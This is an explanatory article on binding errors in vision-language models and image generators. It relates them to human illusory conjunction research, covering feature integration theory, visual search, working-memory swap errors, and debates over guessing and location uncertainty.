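# Binding failures in multimodal models and what illusory conjunction research predicts

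## What binding is and how it fails

Binding means keeping track of which properties belong to which entity. Psychologists and neuroscientists study it mainly in human vision, where the brain has to join colours, shapes and positions into objects. Artificial neural networks face the same problem. In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trace its first description in such networks to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961. It has become a practical problem with multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, while an image generator produces an image from a text prompt. Both can get every part of a scene right and still join the parts wrongly.

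In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) explain what binding is for with two pictures, one of a red square and a blue circle and the other of a blue square and a red circle. Red, blue, square and circle each appear once in each picture, so neither listing nor counting these features distinguishes the two. Adding "left" and "right" to the list does not help either, unless something also records that the red was on the left.

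*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this precisely with two codes. The "feature code" has one entry per feature, 1 if present and 0 if absent. With the order red, blue, square, circle, both pictures have the code (1, 1, 1, 1). The "object code" has one entry per combination of features. With the order red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle, the first picture has the code (1, 0, 0, 1) and the second has (0, 1, 1, 0). The object code determines the feature code, but the reverse does not hold. The amount of information missing from the feature code grows quickly as scenes become more crowded. Huang and colleagues made images with 18 coloured shapes each, and in their test set a perfect feature list provides only 7.0 of the 39.9 bits needed to identify the objects. The other 33 bits or so correspond to about eight billion different sets of objects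 with the same feature list.

People sometimes mix up the features in such scenes too. Psychologists call it an illusory conjunction when a person reports an object that combines features of different objects they were shown, such as a red square after seeing a green square and a red circle. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) write in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* that these errors usually occur when a person's attention is overloaded or they have to answer in a hurry.

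### Dedicated and reusable codes

A system can avoid the ambiguity by giving every combination its own code. With 10 colours and 10 shapes, that takes 100 codes, one for red squares, one for red circles and so on. The twin pictures then activate entirely different codes. But the number of codes grows quickly. Adding ten sizes brings the total to 1,000, and adding ten textures brings it to 10,000. Treisman and Sato (1990), in *Conjunction Search Revisited*, call this a "combinatorial explosion". Dedicated codes also cover only the combinations that the system has already learned, as the review *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (2021) points out.

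Reusing codes greatly reduces the number needed. With one code per feature, the colours and shapes need 20 codes, or 30 with the sizes, and a new combination needs no new code. This is enough for a single object. With two objects in view, however, the active codes again list the features without showing which belong together. Greff and colleagues illustrate this "superposition catastrophe" with a red apple and a green pear, whose codes fit a green apple and a red pear equally well.

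Reusable codes therefore need a way to record which features belong together. Treisman and Sato discuss two ways the brain might do this. It might tag each feature with its location and go through the locations one at a time, which is the core of Treisman's feature integration theory. Or it might use timing and join features whose signals begin together. One proposal for models is that they keep internal markers for the items in an image, called "position IDs", that do not depend on what the items look like.

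The visual cortex seems to code features both separately and in combination. The neuroscientists Reynolds and Desimone describe some cells that respond to an object's orientation whatever its colour, and others that respond to its colour whatever its shape. Treisman and Sato also cite cells that respond to particular pairings of colour and orientation, which looks like a limited stock of dedicated codes.

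*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether a current vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, uses dedicated or reusable codes. The model was shown images of single coloured shapes, and its vectors for them were compared. If it used a dedicated code for each combination of colour and shape, a red square should be no closer to a red circle than to a blue circle. If it used reusable codes, the red square should be closer to the red circle because both are red. The similarities matched the reusable pattern better, with a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.63 for the dedicated pattern. Part of the 0.63 correlation probably arises because both patterns make every object most similar to itself.

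### How models take in a picture or a prompt

A vision-language model's vision encoder divides an image into a grid of small squares, or patches, rather than into objects. The patches are often 16 by 16 pixels, and the encoder turns each one into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents it. Further layers then let the patch embeddings exchange information, so that each comes to reflect its surroundings as well as its own pixels (Vo, *From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). A connector converts the embeddings into a form the language model can use. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, the connector also merges each 2 by 2 block of visual features into one (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). With 16-pixel patches, an image 448 pixels square would give 784 patches and, after merging, 196 visual tokens.

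These tokens then enter the language model's input alongside the words of the question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), which summarises the design of the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, notes that that model treats them like any other token embeddings. A large square may cover dozens of tokens, and a single token may straddle the border between two shapes. The language model generates its answer one token at a time, using transformer attention at each step to draw information from the image.

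Transformer attention is a weighted copying of information between tokens. For every token the model computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) gives the standard formula:

output for token i = Σⱼ softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) vⱼ

Here d is the dimension of the query vectors, and the softmax turns the match between query i and each key j into positive weights that add up to one. If the query for "the colour of the square" matches the keys of the square's patches, the output consists mostly of those patches' values. If it also matches the keys of the circle's patches, the output includes some of the circle's blue. Chodavarapu (2026) stresses in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* that the usual open designs have no part dedicated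 to binding features to objects. The attention layers have to learn binding as a by-product of training.

Human spatial attention, unlike transformer attention, selects one place or object for further processing. Treisman and Sato describe it as a window that people can narrow or widen, normally over one area at a time, although they argue that people can also suppress many scattered locations at once if these share an irrelevant feature. According to the 2024 paper *Interactions between the fovea and the periphery shape misbinding of visual features*, a wide window could produce more binding errors than a narrow one because it takes in the features of several objects. Transformer attention has no such window. Every layer computes it many times, over all available tokens at once, and it connects words with other words as well as with image patches. It may concentrate on one object, but the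 formula doesn't require this. The shared name is therefore not a good enough reason to assume that models, like people, make errors when their attention is overloaded.

Some models compress the image much more. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts. It is a dual encoder. One network turns the whole image into a single vector, another does the same for the whole caption, and the similarity of the two vectors measures how well the image and caption match. Training raises the similarity of true pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones, as described in the textbook *Generative Models* (2026).

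CLIP performs near chance when choosing between an image's correct caption and one that swaps the objects' properties. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025), CLIP chose correctly in 56% of cases on one set of synthetic scenes and in 51% and 50% on two others, where chance is 50%. Yet a simple classifier could read the colour of a given object from the image vector alone with 96% accuracy on the first set, and from the caption vector with 100%. In these two-object scenes, the vectors contained the binding information, but the comparison between image and caption failed to use it.

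This changes when images are crowded: in their 18-object images, Huang and colleagues recovered 48.5% of the binding information from the single summary vector of DINOv2, another vision encoder, and 92.2% from its full set of patch vectors. Vision-language models usually receive the full set, so they start with more binding information than CLIP does. But as Huang and colleagues concede, a model does not necessarily use the information that a classifier can extract from its vectors.

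An image generator works in the opposite direction, starting from pure noise and removing it step by step, as *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) explains. In the system of the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), a vision-language model turns the prompt into vectors, a transformer denoises a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder produces the pixels. The prompt steers the denoising through the transformer's attention. Earlier transformer-based generators mostly had a separate attention step from image to text, whereas most leading ones now put text and image tokens into one sequence, according to *TIDE* (2026). At every step, the region turning into a square can therefore draw on "red", "blue" and the half-finished circle beside it, and only what the model has learned keeps the wrong word from getting a high attention weight.

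### Which errors are binding errors

A model makes a binding error when its output attaches a property, constraint or instruction from the input to the wrong entity. In a case reproduced by Huang and colleagues, researchers asked a vision-language model to describe one block of a grid puzzle, and it answered "a triangle with an X inside", which mixed that block with its neighbour. Such errors became much rarer when the researchers cut the grid into separate images.

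Models can misplace constraints in the same way. If a user asks for a product description of at most 50 words and a press release that leaves out the price, a model might return a long description without the price and a 50-word press release that includes it. It has then followed both constraints, but each in the wrong text. A model can also swap instructions, for example by summarising the first paragraph and translating the second when asked to do the reverse. All of these can reasonably be called binding failures, since Greff and colleagues explicitly count concepts, behaviours and goals among the entities that a network has to keep separate. Using one term for the errors does not imply that they share a cause.

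A binding error requires at least two entities. If a user asks for one letter that is short, formal and in French, and the model writes an informal one, the model has dropped a constraint rather than moved it to another entity.

A total score may not distinguish binding failures from other errors. An omission leaves out something that was in the input, and an invention adds something that was not. In a misperception, the system gets a property of the right object slightly wrong, such as reporting red as orange. A guess has little or no connection with the input. Researchers call a report of a feature that was nowhere in the display a feature error, and they use these errors mainly to estimate how often people guess. The table scores six possible answers to one trial, a picture of a red square and a blue circle with a request to name every object and its colour.

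| Answer | Scored as | Colours on the right shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | Correct | 2 of 2 |
| Blue square, red circle | Binding error | 0 of 2 |
| Red square | Omission | 1 of 2 |
| Red square, blue circle, green triangle | Invention | 2 of 2 |
| Orange square, blue circle | Feature error, probably misperception | 1 of 2 |
| Green square, blue circle | Feature error, probably a guess | 1 of 2 |

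Some answers contain two errors. Answering only "a red circle" is a binding error, because red is assigned to the wrong object, and also an omission, because an object is missing. The last two rows include "probably" because a single trial can't separate misperceptions from guesses. Over many trials, misperceptions cluster near the true colour, while guesses scatter. The 2023 paper *People with higher autistic traits show stronger binding for color–shape associations* and other memory papers use the term "swap error" for a binding error in which people asked to recall one item's colour give another's.

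Guesses cause the most trouble because a guess can match the other object's colour by luck. Suppose the square is red, the other object is blue, and a person asked for the square's colour guesses evenly among ten colours. On average, one guess in ten will be red and correct, one will be blue and look like a binding error, and eight will be colours that were not shown, which count as feature errors. We should therefore expect one false binding error for every eight feature errors. If 100 trials yield 12 reports of blue and 16 of absent colours, about 2 of the 12 are probably luck, which leaves 10 to explain. This correction assumes that people guess evenly among all ten colours. A person who noticed both colours but not where they were would guess only between red and blue and make no feature errors, so the correction would miss those guesses.

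With models, researchers can check for guessing more directly by removing the picture. Chodavarapu gave several open models questions with three options. For colour questions, one wrong option was the colour of another object in the scene and the other was an unrelated colour, so a wrong answer suggests which kind of mistake the model made. He then repeated the test with a plain grey image. LLaVA-1.5, an older model, fell from 56.2% to 34.3% on the colour questions, close to the 33.3% expected by chance, so it had been using the picture. Idefics2 still scored 54.3% on the colour questions with the grey image. On questions about parts and wholes, such as whether the man wears the pants or the pants wear the man, LLaVA-1.5 did slightly better with the grey image than with the real one, so mistakes on such questions are very weak evidence about visual binding.

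The next question is whether the conditions that produce illusory conjunctions in people also predict which requests models will get wrong. Not every condition has a counterpart in models. A brief display, for example, is hard to imitate because the image tokens stay available to a model for as long as it is writing. Load, meaning the demand created by the number of items or by a second task, is easier to apply to models, as is the degree to which objects share features. Length alone could also predict errors, since a request with more parts offers more chances to fail. The human findings are useful only if they predict errors better than length does, for instance by identifying which of two requests with equally many parts will lead a model to put a property or a constraint in the wrong place.

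## The case that human binding needs attention

Feature integration theory, which the psychologist Anne Treisman and her colleagues developed from 1977 onwards, is the best-known explanation of illusory conjunctions. Its central claim is that people need focused attention to join features correctly whenever several objects are in view. Kristjánsson (2020) describes the theory as still remarkably influential after four decades of tests that have sometimes supported and sometimes corrected it. If the claim is right, it explains why some displays cause binding errors while others with just as many parts do not.

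### Two stages of seeing

In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) divide seeing into two stages. In the first, the visual system registers colours, orientations, directions of movement and other features automatically, across the whole field of view at once. In the second, attention moves from one location to the next and joins the features at each location into one object. They call attention the "glue" that holds the features together.

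The visual system joins even unattended features before a person becomes aware of them, so nobody sees a shape that has no colour. Without attention, however, how the features are joined depends on knowledge and chance. People know the usual colours of the sun and sky, so even an inattentive person is unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky. They have no such knowledge to go on when a red N appears beside a green X, so those features may combine at random.

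The theory applies only to features that the brain analyses separately, as it seems to do with colour and shape. Other pairs of features may join automatically, and Treisman and Gelade leave it to experiments to establish which. They admit that this extreme form of the theory at first seemed implausible to them, so they tested it in several unrelated ways.

### Searching for one feature or for a combination

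Visual search provided much of the early support. In one of Treisman and Gelade's experiments, six people looked at cards of scattered letters and pressed one key if a target was present and another if it was not. The other letters were always green Xs and brown Ts. In the conjunction condition, the target was a green T, which shared its color with half the other letters and its shape with the other half, so neither feature alone identified it. In the feature condition, the target was any blue letter or any S, so one feature was enough. The cards held 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters, and the table shows how many milliseconds each additional letter added to the response time.

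| Target | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Green T (conjunction) | 28.7 | 67.1 |
| Blue letter or S (feature) | 3.1 | 25.1 |

Based on the fitted lines, people took about 1.26 seconds to find the green T among 30 letters, but only about 0.54 seconds to find a blue letter or an S. When the card had only one letter, the difference disappeared, with the green T taking 422 milliseconds to recognise and the other targets 426 to 446. The green T is therefore no harder to recognise in itself, but it is harder to find when other letters share its colour or shape.

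The ratio between the two columns is evidence of how people searched. Suppose they check letters one at a time and stop when they find the target. If the target is absent, they check all n letters, but if it is present, they check (n + 1)/2 on average. Each additional letter should then add half as much time when the target is present as when it is absent. For the green T, the ratio was 0.43, close to a half, and response times rose with the number of letters in an almost perfectly straight line. For the blue letter or S, it was 0.12, which does not fit a letter-by-letter search.

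Treisman and Gelade tested whether people search item by item just because a task is hard. They compared an easy conjunction search, for a red O among green Os and red Ns, with a difficult one that used similar letters in very similar inks. When the target was present, the easy search took 20.5 milliseconds per item and the difficult one took 55.1. In both, search time rose in a straight line with the number of items, and the slope for present targets was roughly half the slope for absent ones. They also tested whether the green T was hard to find because it resembled every other letter on the card, by asking people to find a medium-sized ellipse among larger and smaller ones, which it also resembled. This search was even slower, at up to about three seconds, but the times levelled off as ellipses were added instead of rising in a straight line.

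Practice did not remove the effect either. Two people completed 13 blocks of the green T search, 1,664 trials in all. They became faster over the first seven blocks, but their search times still rose linearly with the number of letters. If practice had given them a dedicated code for "green T", they should have found it at a glance.

These experiments tested very few people, although the patterns were consistent across them. A bigger limitation is that search times are indirect evidence. They show that people slow down when they have to check a combination of features, but not that features separate and recombine incorrectly when people can't check.

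### Coloured letters between digits

In *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* (1982), Treisman and Schmidt ran five experiments to look for these errors directly. *The eye that binds* (Reuther, Chakravarthi and Hunt, 2019) explains that people had two tasks. The main one was to report two digits, one on each side of the display, and the secondary one concerned the items between them. To read both digits, people had to spread their attention across the whole display, which vanished before they could attend to the items one by one.

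*Principles of feature integration in visual perception* (Prinzmetal, 1981) describes one of these experiments, in which a row of three coloured letters appeared briefly with black digits on either side. People reported the digits first and then said whether a particular target, such as a red N, had been among the letters. There were five possible colours and five possible letters. The table gives an example of each type of display.

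| Display | Example when the target is a red N | How a person could wrongly see a red N | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Red N, green X, blue S | Not applicable | 68% |
| Conjunction | Green N, red X, blue S | By mistaking green for red, or by giving the N the X's red | 35% |
| Feature | Green N, brown X, blue S | By mistaking green for red | 22% |

The evidence for true miscombination is the difference between the false report rates of 35% and 22%. Both displays without a target contain a green N that a person might mistake for a red one, and people can guess "yes" to either, so misperception and guessing should produce about as many false reports in both. Only the conjunction display also has red elsewhere, so Treisman and Schmidt attribute its additional 13 percentage points to people who registered the red and the N correctly and then joined them.

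No colour or letter appears twice in these examples, which makes the errors easier to interpret. If two of the letters had been red, people could have swapped their colours without making a visible mistake.

Someone who noticed some red and an N might answer "yes" when asked about a red N without having seen one. Treisman and Schmidt addressed this with a matching task, in which people saw five coloured letters and said whether any two were identical in both colour and shape. Some displays gave more opportunities than others to produce a false match by joining features wrongly. The number of these opportunities predicted people's errors independently of how many features matched overall, so counting matching features cannot fully explain the errors.

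*Intrusions into the shadow of attention* (Henderson and McClelland, 2020) describes another of the experiments, which used four coloured shapes. Each shape had its own colour, but all were either circles or triangles, large or small, and filled or hollow, so the shapes shared some of these features. After the display, a marker showed which shape to describe. People reported features of the other shapes more often than features that had not been shown, which is the standard sign of illusory conjunctions. This excess disappeared when Treisman and Schmidt removed the digit task.

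Removing the digits changed more than people's attention. People knew in advance where the target would appear. They could also describe it immediately, and the exposure times differed, as Navon and Ehrlich (1995) point out in *Illusory conjunctions*. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of attention from the effects of memory and uncertainty about location. Experiments that kept the second task and varied where people attended provide better evidence that attention matters.

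### Where attention goes and how far features travel

In *Illusory Conjunctions Inside and Outside the Focus of Attention*, Cohen and Ivry (1989) showed people two digits and two coloured letters. They told people in advance where the digits would appear, and placed the letters either between the digits, inside the attended area, or outside it. When both letters were outside, people combined the colour of one with the shape of the other only if the letters were less than one degree apart, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. When both were inside, people made these errors whatever the distance between the letters. Cohen and Ivry conclude that attention works like an expandable spotlight and joins all the features it covers.

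Henderson and McClelland repeated the experiment with 18 people and found a similar overall pattern, but a closer analysis showed that the location of the second letter, which supplied the wrong colour, made little difference. Errors were most common when the target letter lay just inside a digit, on the side nearer to the centre of gaze. They propose that attending to a digit casts a "shadow" towards the centre of gaze. People process a letter in the shadow poorly and can see it in a colour from elsewhere. On this account, diverted attention still causes binding errors, but the two letters do not have to fall within the same attended area.

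They also tested whether people saw the letters correctly and then forgot which colour went where while reporting the digits. When people knew they would report the letter first, the illusory conjunctions disappeared, perhaps because they gave the digits less priority. In another experiment, people learned the order of report only after the display had gone. Reporting the letter first reduced the errors but did not eliminate them, so forgetting can explain only some of them.

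Errors between close neighbours are weaker evidence for the theory. Henderson and McClelland cite a 1995 experiment by Prinzmetal, Henderson and Ivry, in which people mixed up tightly spaced letters whether or not they had a second task, and even when the display stayed up for 15 seconds. These errors may come from crowding, in which nearby items make each other harder to perceive. The case for attention therefore depends mainly on errors between items that are far apart, which usually occur only when the display is brief and people have a second task.

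Attention can also matter when the number of items stays the same. Reuther and colleagues describe an experiment by Briand and Klein in which people looked for an R in a pair of letters. The pair P and Q contains the parts of an R, because the Q can supply the diagonal stroke, but the pair P and B does not. If attention keeps the parts of each letter together, directing it to the pair in advance should help more with P and Q than with P and B. It did when the cue appeared near the letters, but not when the cue appeared at the centre of the screen.

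Attention usually moves to a new location just before the eyes do. If binding needs attention, it should then improve at that location and worsen elsewhere. Reuther and colleagues tested this in their own experiments and found little sign that eye movements disrupted binding, which suggests that a brief shift of attention isn't always enough to cause binding errors.

### Grouping, similarity and expectation

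If unattended features really combined at random, it would not matter which objects they came from. Several experiments show that it does.

Prinzmetal asked 12 people to look for a plus sign among circles, in displays that lasted 80 milliseconds on average. The important displays had no plus, but one circle contained a vertical line and another a horizontal line. He rearranged the circles to put the two lines in the same row or in different rows, without moving the lines. People reported a plus in 22% of trials when the lines were in the same row and in 15% when they were in different rows. When both lines had the same orientation, and so could not form a plus, the figures were 7% and 5%. Five people remarked without prompting that they had seen more pluses or lines than the instructions allowed for. Some of these errors were evidently perceived rather than guessed.

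People also miscombine features more often when the features are similar. Ivry and Prinzmetal (1991), in *Effect of feature similarity on illusory conjunctions*, showed people two coloured letters between digits for about 92 milliseconds. After they corrected for guessing, illusory conjunctions made up 14.6% of responses when the two colours were similar, such as green and blue, and 8.1% when they were dissimilar. A second experiment varied the similarity of the letters' shapes instead, and the rates were 10.0% for similar shapes and 3.9% for dissimilar ones.

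Treisman and Schmidt had found that colours moved no more often between items that were alike in shape, size and filling, whereas Ivry and Prinzmetal varied the similarity of the colours themselves. Two objects may therefore need to be alike in the property that moves between them.

In a third experiment, Ivry and Prinzmetal packed five letters tightly together and dropped the digit task. People almost never reported a colour that was absent, but they made illusory conjunctions in 25.6% of trials with similar colours and 22.1% with dissimilar ones. Since they so rarely reported absent colours, they probably weren't guessing among all possible colours, though they may have been guessing between the two shown. The high error rate is hard to reconcile with the attention account, because people had no second task. It fits better with the idea that crowding causes errors between close neighbours.

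Knowledge also constrains binding errors. Ivry and Prinzmetal cite earlier work in which colours moved between letters less often when the letters were in different syllables, in both real and invented words. Reuther and colleagues suggest that expectations help people bind the features of everyday objects correctly, since people know that grass is green and the sky is blue. But a car could be almost any colour, so someone who gives one car the colour of another has no reason to notice the mistake. Illusory conjunctions may therefore be more common in daily life than people realise. The same expectations could cause errors when a familiar object has an unusual colour, because a person who isn't attending to it may fill in the usual one.

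All this rules out the simplest version of the theory, in which unattended features are not tied to locations and recombine at random. The visual system seems to keep rough information about where features came from and which group they belong to. Rival accounts attribute the errors to noise in this location information or to guessing.

### Damage to the parietal lobes

If people bind features by attending to locations, someone who loses track of locations should make binding errors even with plenty of time. Stacia Friedman-Hill, Lynn Robertson and Treisman tested a patient known as R.M. for a 1995 study in *Science*, which UC Davis describes in *Patient Reveals Clues to How Brain 'Binds' Images Together*. Two strokes in the early 1990s had damaged his posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in processing space. When the researchers showed him a red X and a yellow O, he said he saw a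 yellow X. He also said that colours kept shifting or floated off to one side.

According to an abstract on SciSpace, R.M. miscombined colours and shapes even under free viewing. Healthy people usually make such errors at a distance only when the display is very brief. R.M. also could not judge the absolute or relative locations of objects. The abstract proposes that an inadequate representation of space explains both problems.

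This is strong evidence that binding depends on spatial information, but it is less clear that a loss of attention caused the binding failures. *A world unglued*, a review of simultanagnosia (trouble seeing more than one object at a time), notes that the theory allows for either impaired spatial processing or limited spatial attention. R.M.'s case alone cannot show which mattered more.

Another patient, described in *Attention and Feature Integration*, provides better evidence about attention. She had damage to one parietal lobe. When a digit task kept her attention in the middle of the display, she made many more illusory conjunctions on the side opposite the damage than on the same side. Without the digit task, the errors on the opposite side fell sharply. Her brain damage was the same in both conditions, so it can't explain the change by itself, although this is a single case.

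Work on the visual system also suggests why more objects should lead to more errors. Each visual neuron responds to a limited part of the scene, called its receptive field. According to *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts*, Reynolds and Desimone report that the number of wrong combinations grows exponentially with the number of objects in a receptive field. In their view, narrowing attention prevents these errors.

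### Swap errors in memory

Treisman and Gelade suggested in 1980 that features might separate again in memory, even after attention had joined them correctly. Memory researchers can now test this by asking people to reproduce a feature on a continuous scale. For example, a person sees red dots moving in one direction and blue dots moving in another. After a delay, a red arrow appears and the person turns it to match the red dots' direction. An answer close to the blue dots' direction is probably a swap error.

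Zokaei, Heider and Husain (2014), in *Attention is Required for Maintenance of Feature Binding in Visual Working Memory*, analysed such answers with a model that Bays, Catalao and Husain had introduced in 2009. The model treats the answers as a mixture of three types:

probability of answer x = α φ(x − t) + β (1/m) Σᵢ φ(x − nᵢ) + γ/2π

Here t is the correct direction, the nᵢ are the directions of the m other items, and φ is a bell-shaped curve wrapped around a circle. α, β and γ add up to one and are the shares of answers near the correct direction, answers near another item's direction (swap errors), and random guesses spread evenly around the circle. The width of the curve measures how precisely people remember a direction.

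In the first experiment, people saw two patches of moving dots for half a second. In two thirds of the trials, a ring of six letters appeared during the delay that followed, and they had to find an X or a Z in it. The search was easy when the other letters were all Os and hard when they were a mixture. Because the dots had already gone, the search could not interfere with how people first saw them. The hard search produced more swap errors than no search, with no significant change in precision or guessing.

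Two further experiments also found more swap errors. One used tilted bars instead of moving dots, and the other used an even harder search through 12 letters. Each effect size in the table is the reported t value divided by the square root of the number of people. This equals the average increase in swap errors divided by the standard deviation of individual people's increases.

| What people remembered | People analysed | Hardest search against no search | Hardest search against easy search |
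|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of dots | 11 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Tilt of bars | 15 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Direction of dots, with a 12-letter search | 13 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

These effects are large, but the samples are small, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. The comparison with the easy search is more informative, since people in both conditions had to search and press a key. Guessing also increased in some conditions of the third experiment, though not steadily with difficulty. Zokaei and colleagues warn that a significant rise in swap errors without a significant rise in guessing does not prove that attention affects only binding.

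A demanding auditory task during the delay also increased misbinding, so the resource that protects remembered combinations may be more general than the spatial attention in the original theory. Not all researchers agree that combinations need special protection. Zokaei and colleagues cite several experiments in which a second task harmed memory for single features as much as memory for combinations. But those experiments mostly asked people whether something had changed, a method that does not separate swap errors from guesses.

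Misbinding also depends on the type of demand. Fallon, Mattiesing and colleagues (2018), in *Ignoring versus updating in working memory reveal differential roles of attention*, showed people two pairs of coloured arrows, one after the other, and analysed data from 83 of them. In some trials people had to remember the first pair and ignore the second, and in others they had to replace the first pair with the second. Ignoring the new arrows increased misbinding compared with an equally long delay without them, but replacing the old arrows did not. In both cases people saw four arrows and had to remember two, so the number of items they saw cannot explain the difference.

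### What the theory predicts

Feature integration theory, together with its extension to memory, makes the following predictions about people:

1. Illusory conjunctions require at least two objects that differ in the same kinds of feature, such as two letters with different colours.
2. Additional items barely slow the search for a target with a unique feature, but each one adds time when only the target's combination of features is unique.
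3. People notice the boundary between two textures at a glance if the textures differ in a single feature, but not if they differ only in how the same features combine.
4. A brief display or a demanding second task increases conjunction errors more than feature errors.
5. People can detect a feature without knowing where it is, but they can identify a combination correctly only if they have located it.
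6. The individual features of ignored objects can interfere with another task, but the way those features combine should make no difference.
7. Directing attention to an object in advance reduces binding errors at its location.
8. Familiar combinations, such as green grass, are safer than arbitrary ones, unless an object has an unexpected colour.
9. People who cannot locate objects make binding errors even when they have plenty of time to look.
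10. A demanding task between study and test increases swap errors, even if people bound the features correctly at first.
11. Of two displays with equally many items, the one whose features can recombine into the target causes more false reports of it, particularly when people cannot attend to each item in turn.

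## The case that many human binding errors are guesses or misplacements

Critics of feature integration theory agree that people report combinations of features that were never shown, but they disagree about why. Someone who sees a green N and a red X and reports a red N may have guessed the colour, misjudged where the red was, or mistaken the X for an N. A guess is not evidence about binding, and misjudged locations should mainly cause mix-ups between neighbouring items. The cause therefore determines what, if anything, we can predict about models from the human errors.

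### How many errors are guesses

Henderson and McClelland corrected for guessing when they repeated Cohen and Ivry's experiment, in which people saw two letters of different colours and reported one of them, the target. They used four colours, two of which were absent from each display, so someone who guesses evenly should make half as many conjunction errors as feature errors:

estimated illusory conjunctions = conjunction errors − ½ × feature errors

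In one of Cohen and Ivry's experiments, people reported the target in the other letter's colour in 11.6% of trials and in an absent colour in 16.3%. If guesses produce the other letter's colour half as often as an absent colour, they explain 8.15 of the 11.6 percentage points and leave 3.45. By this estimate, guesses account for about 70% of the conjunction errors. The table applies the same arithmetic to three of Henderson and McClelland's experiments.

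| Experiment | Conjunction errors | Feature errors | Expected from guessing | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Ivry | 11.6% | 16.3% | 8.15% | 3.45% |
| Replication | 7.9% | 5.9% | 2.95% | 4.95% |
| Replication with more trials and more target letters | 6.1% | 3.3% | 1.65% | 4.45% |
| Digits shown but ignored | 4.2% | 10.6% | 5.30% | −1.10% |

In both replications, the estimated rate was small but significantly above zero. Guessing played a smaller part than in the original, perhaps because Henderson and McClelland used a grey background, which they thought made the colours look less alike than a black one did.

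The corrected rate in the last row is negative, which a true rate can't be, so the correction has a weakness. The result may be due to chance, but Henderson and McClelland suggest that people noticed the other letter's colour and ruled it out, because the two letters never shared a colour. The correction removes too much if people also did this in the other experiments, and too little if they instead guessed between the two colours they had seen.

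### Uncertainty about where a feature was

*A Formal Theory of Feature Binding in Object Perception* (Ashby, Prinzmetal and colleagues, 1996) argues that the traditional way of detecting illusory conjunctions is "fundamentally flawed". Researchers had usually checked whether conjunction errors outnumbered feature errors, but the result depends on how many colours there are. If there are five colours and four are in the display, someone who guesses evenly makes three conjunction errors for every feature error without miscombining any features.

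Their alternative is a multinomial model, which breaks each response into steps and gives every step a probability. In a simplified version for the colours of two letters, a person registers the target's colour with probability t and the other letter's colour with probability n. If they register both, they match each colour to the right letter with probability b. The example uses t = 0.7, n = 0.6 and b = 0.9.

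| Colours registered | Probability | Colour reported for the target |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.42 | The right one nine times in ten, otherwise the other letter's |
| Only the target's | 0.28 | The right one |
| Only the other letter's | 0.18 | A guess |
| Neither | 0.12 | A guess |

True miscombinations occur in 4.2% of trials, a tenth of the first row. If people guess evenly among four colours, they make conjunction errors in 11.7% of trials and feature errors in 15%, and the simple correction gives exactly 4.2%. If people who registered only the other letter's colour instead rule it out and guess among the remaining three, conjunction errors fall to 7.2% and feature errors rise to 18%. The correction then gives −1.8%, although the true miscombination rate is still 4.2%.

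A multinomial model can do better than the simple correction because researchers fit it to all the response types together, including those with the wrong letter. But fitting it takes a lot of data. Henderson and McClelland used the simple correction because the rarer errors were too few to give stable estimates.

Ashby and colleagues also propose that b is less than one because people are unsure where each feature was. Suppose the apparent position of each colour has a normally distributed random error with standard deviation σ, and people give the left-hand letter whichever colour seems further left. Two letters a distance d apart then exchange colours with probability Φ(−d/(σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 24% when d equals σ, 8% when d is 2σ and 0.2% when d is 4σ. If unattended features instead recombined at random, as in the simplest version of feature integration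 theory, distance would make no difference. Ashby and colleagues' model fitted the data from two new experiments better than a model derived from Treisman and Schmidt's theory.

Defenders of the theory can accept much of this, because attention may make locations precise. *The structure of illusory conjunctions reveals hierarchical binding of multipart objects* describes a later version of the theory in which attention selects a region and, if the region is too wide to isolate one object, people sample features from it at random. Vul and Rich (2010) found evidence for such sampling in *Independent Sampling of Features Enables Conscious Perception of Bound Objects*. When they made it harder to tell which letter a cue indicated, people were as likely to take the letter from one item and the colour from another as both from the same item.

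Errors between distant letters are harder to attribute to location noise. In one of Henderson and McClelland's conditions, the estimated rate of illusory conjunctions was 5.6% for letters 1.6 degrees apart and 5.7% for letters 4.8 degrees apart, on opposite sides of the centre of gaze. Letters further from the centre are harder to locate, which could partly offset the greater distance. When the digits were closer to the centre, the rate did fall with distance, from 5.7% to 1.8%, but Henderson and McClelland attribute this to the target letter's position relative to the digits, not to the distance between the letters.

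### Mistaking one item for another

Donk (1999), in *Illusory conjunctions are an illusion*, makes the more radical objection that apparent binding errors may come from confusing a non-target with a target. In a typical experiment, a person sees a red T and a green O and has to report the T and its colour. If they report a green T, they may have mistaken the O for a T and reported its colour correctly, in which case no colour has moved between letters. The usual experiments cannot distinguish this from a binding error.

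Donk therefore changed the procedure in four experiments to separate the two kinds of error, and concluded that conjunction errors between colour and letter identity did not come from faulty binding. Two further experiments used the usual procedure and produced the familiar pattern of results, which Donk again attributed to confusion between targets and non-targets.

Prinzmetal, Diedrichsen and Ivry's reply, *Illusory conjunctions are alive and well* (2001), concedes that such confusion could produce some conjunction reports but argues that it cannot explain many other findings. Donk replied again the same year, and the exchange ended without agreement.

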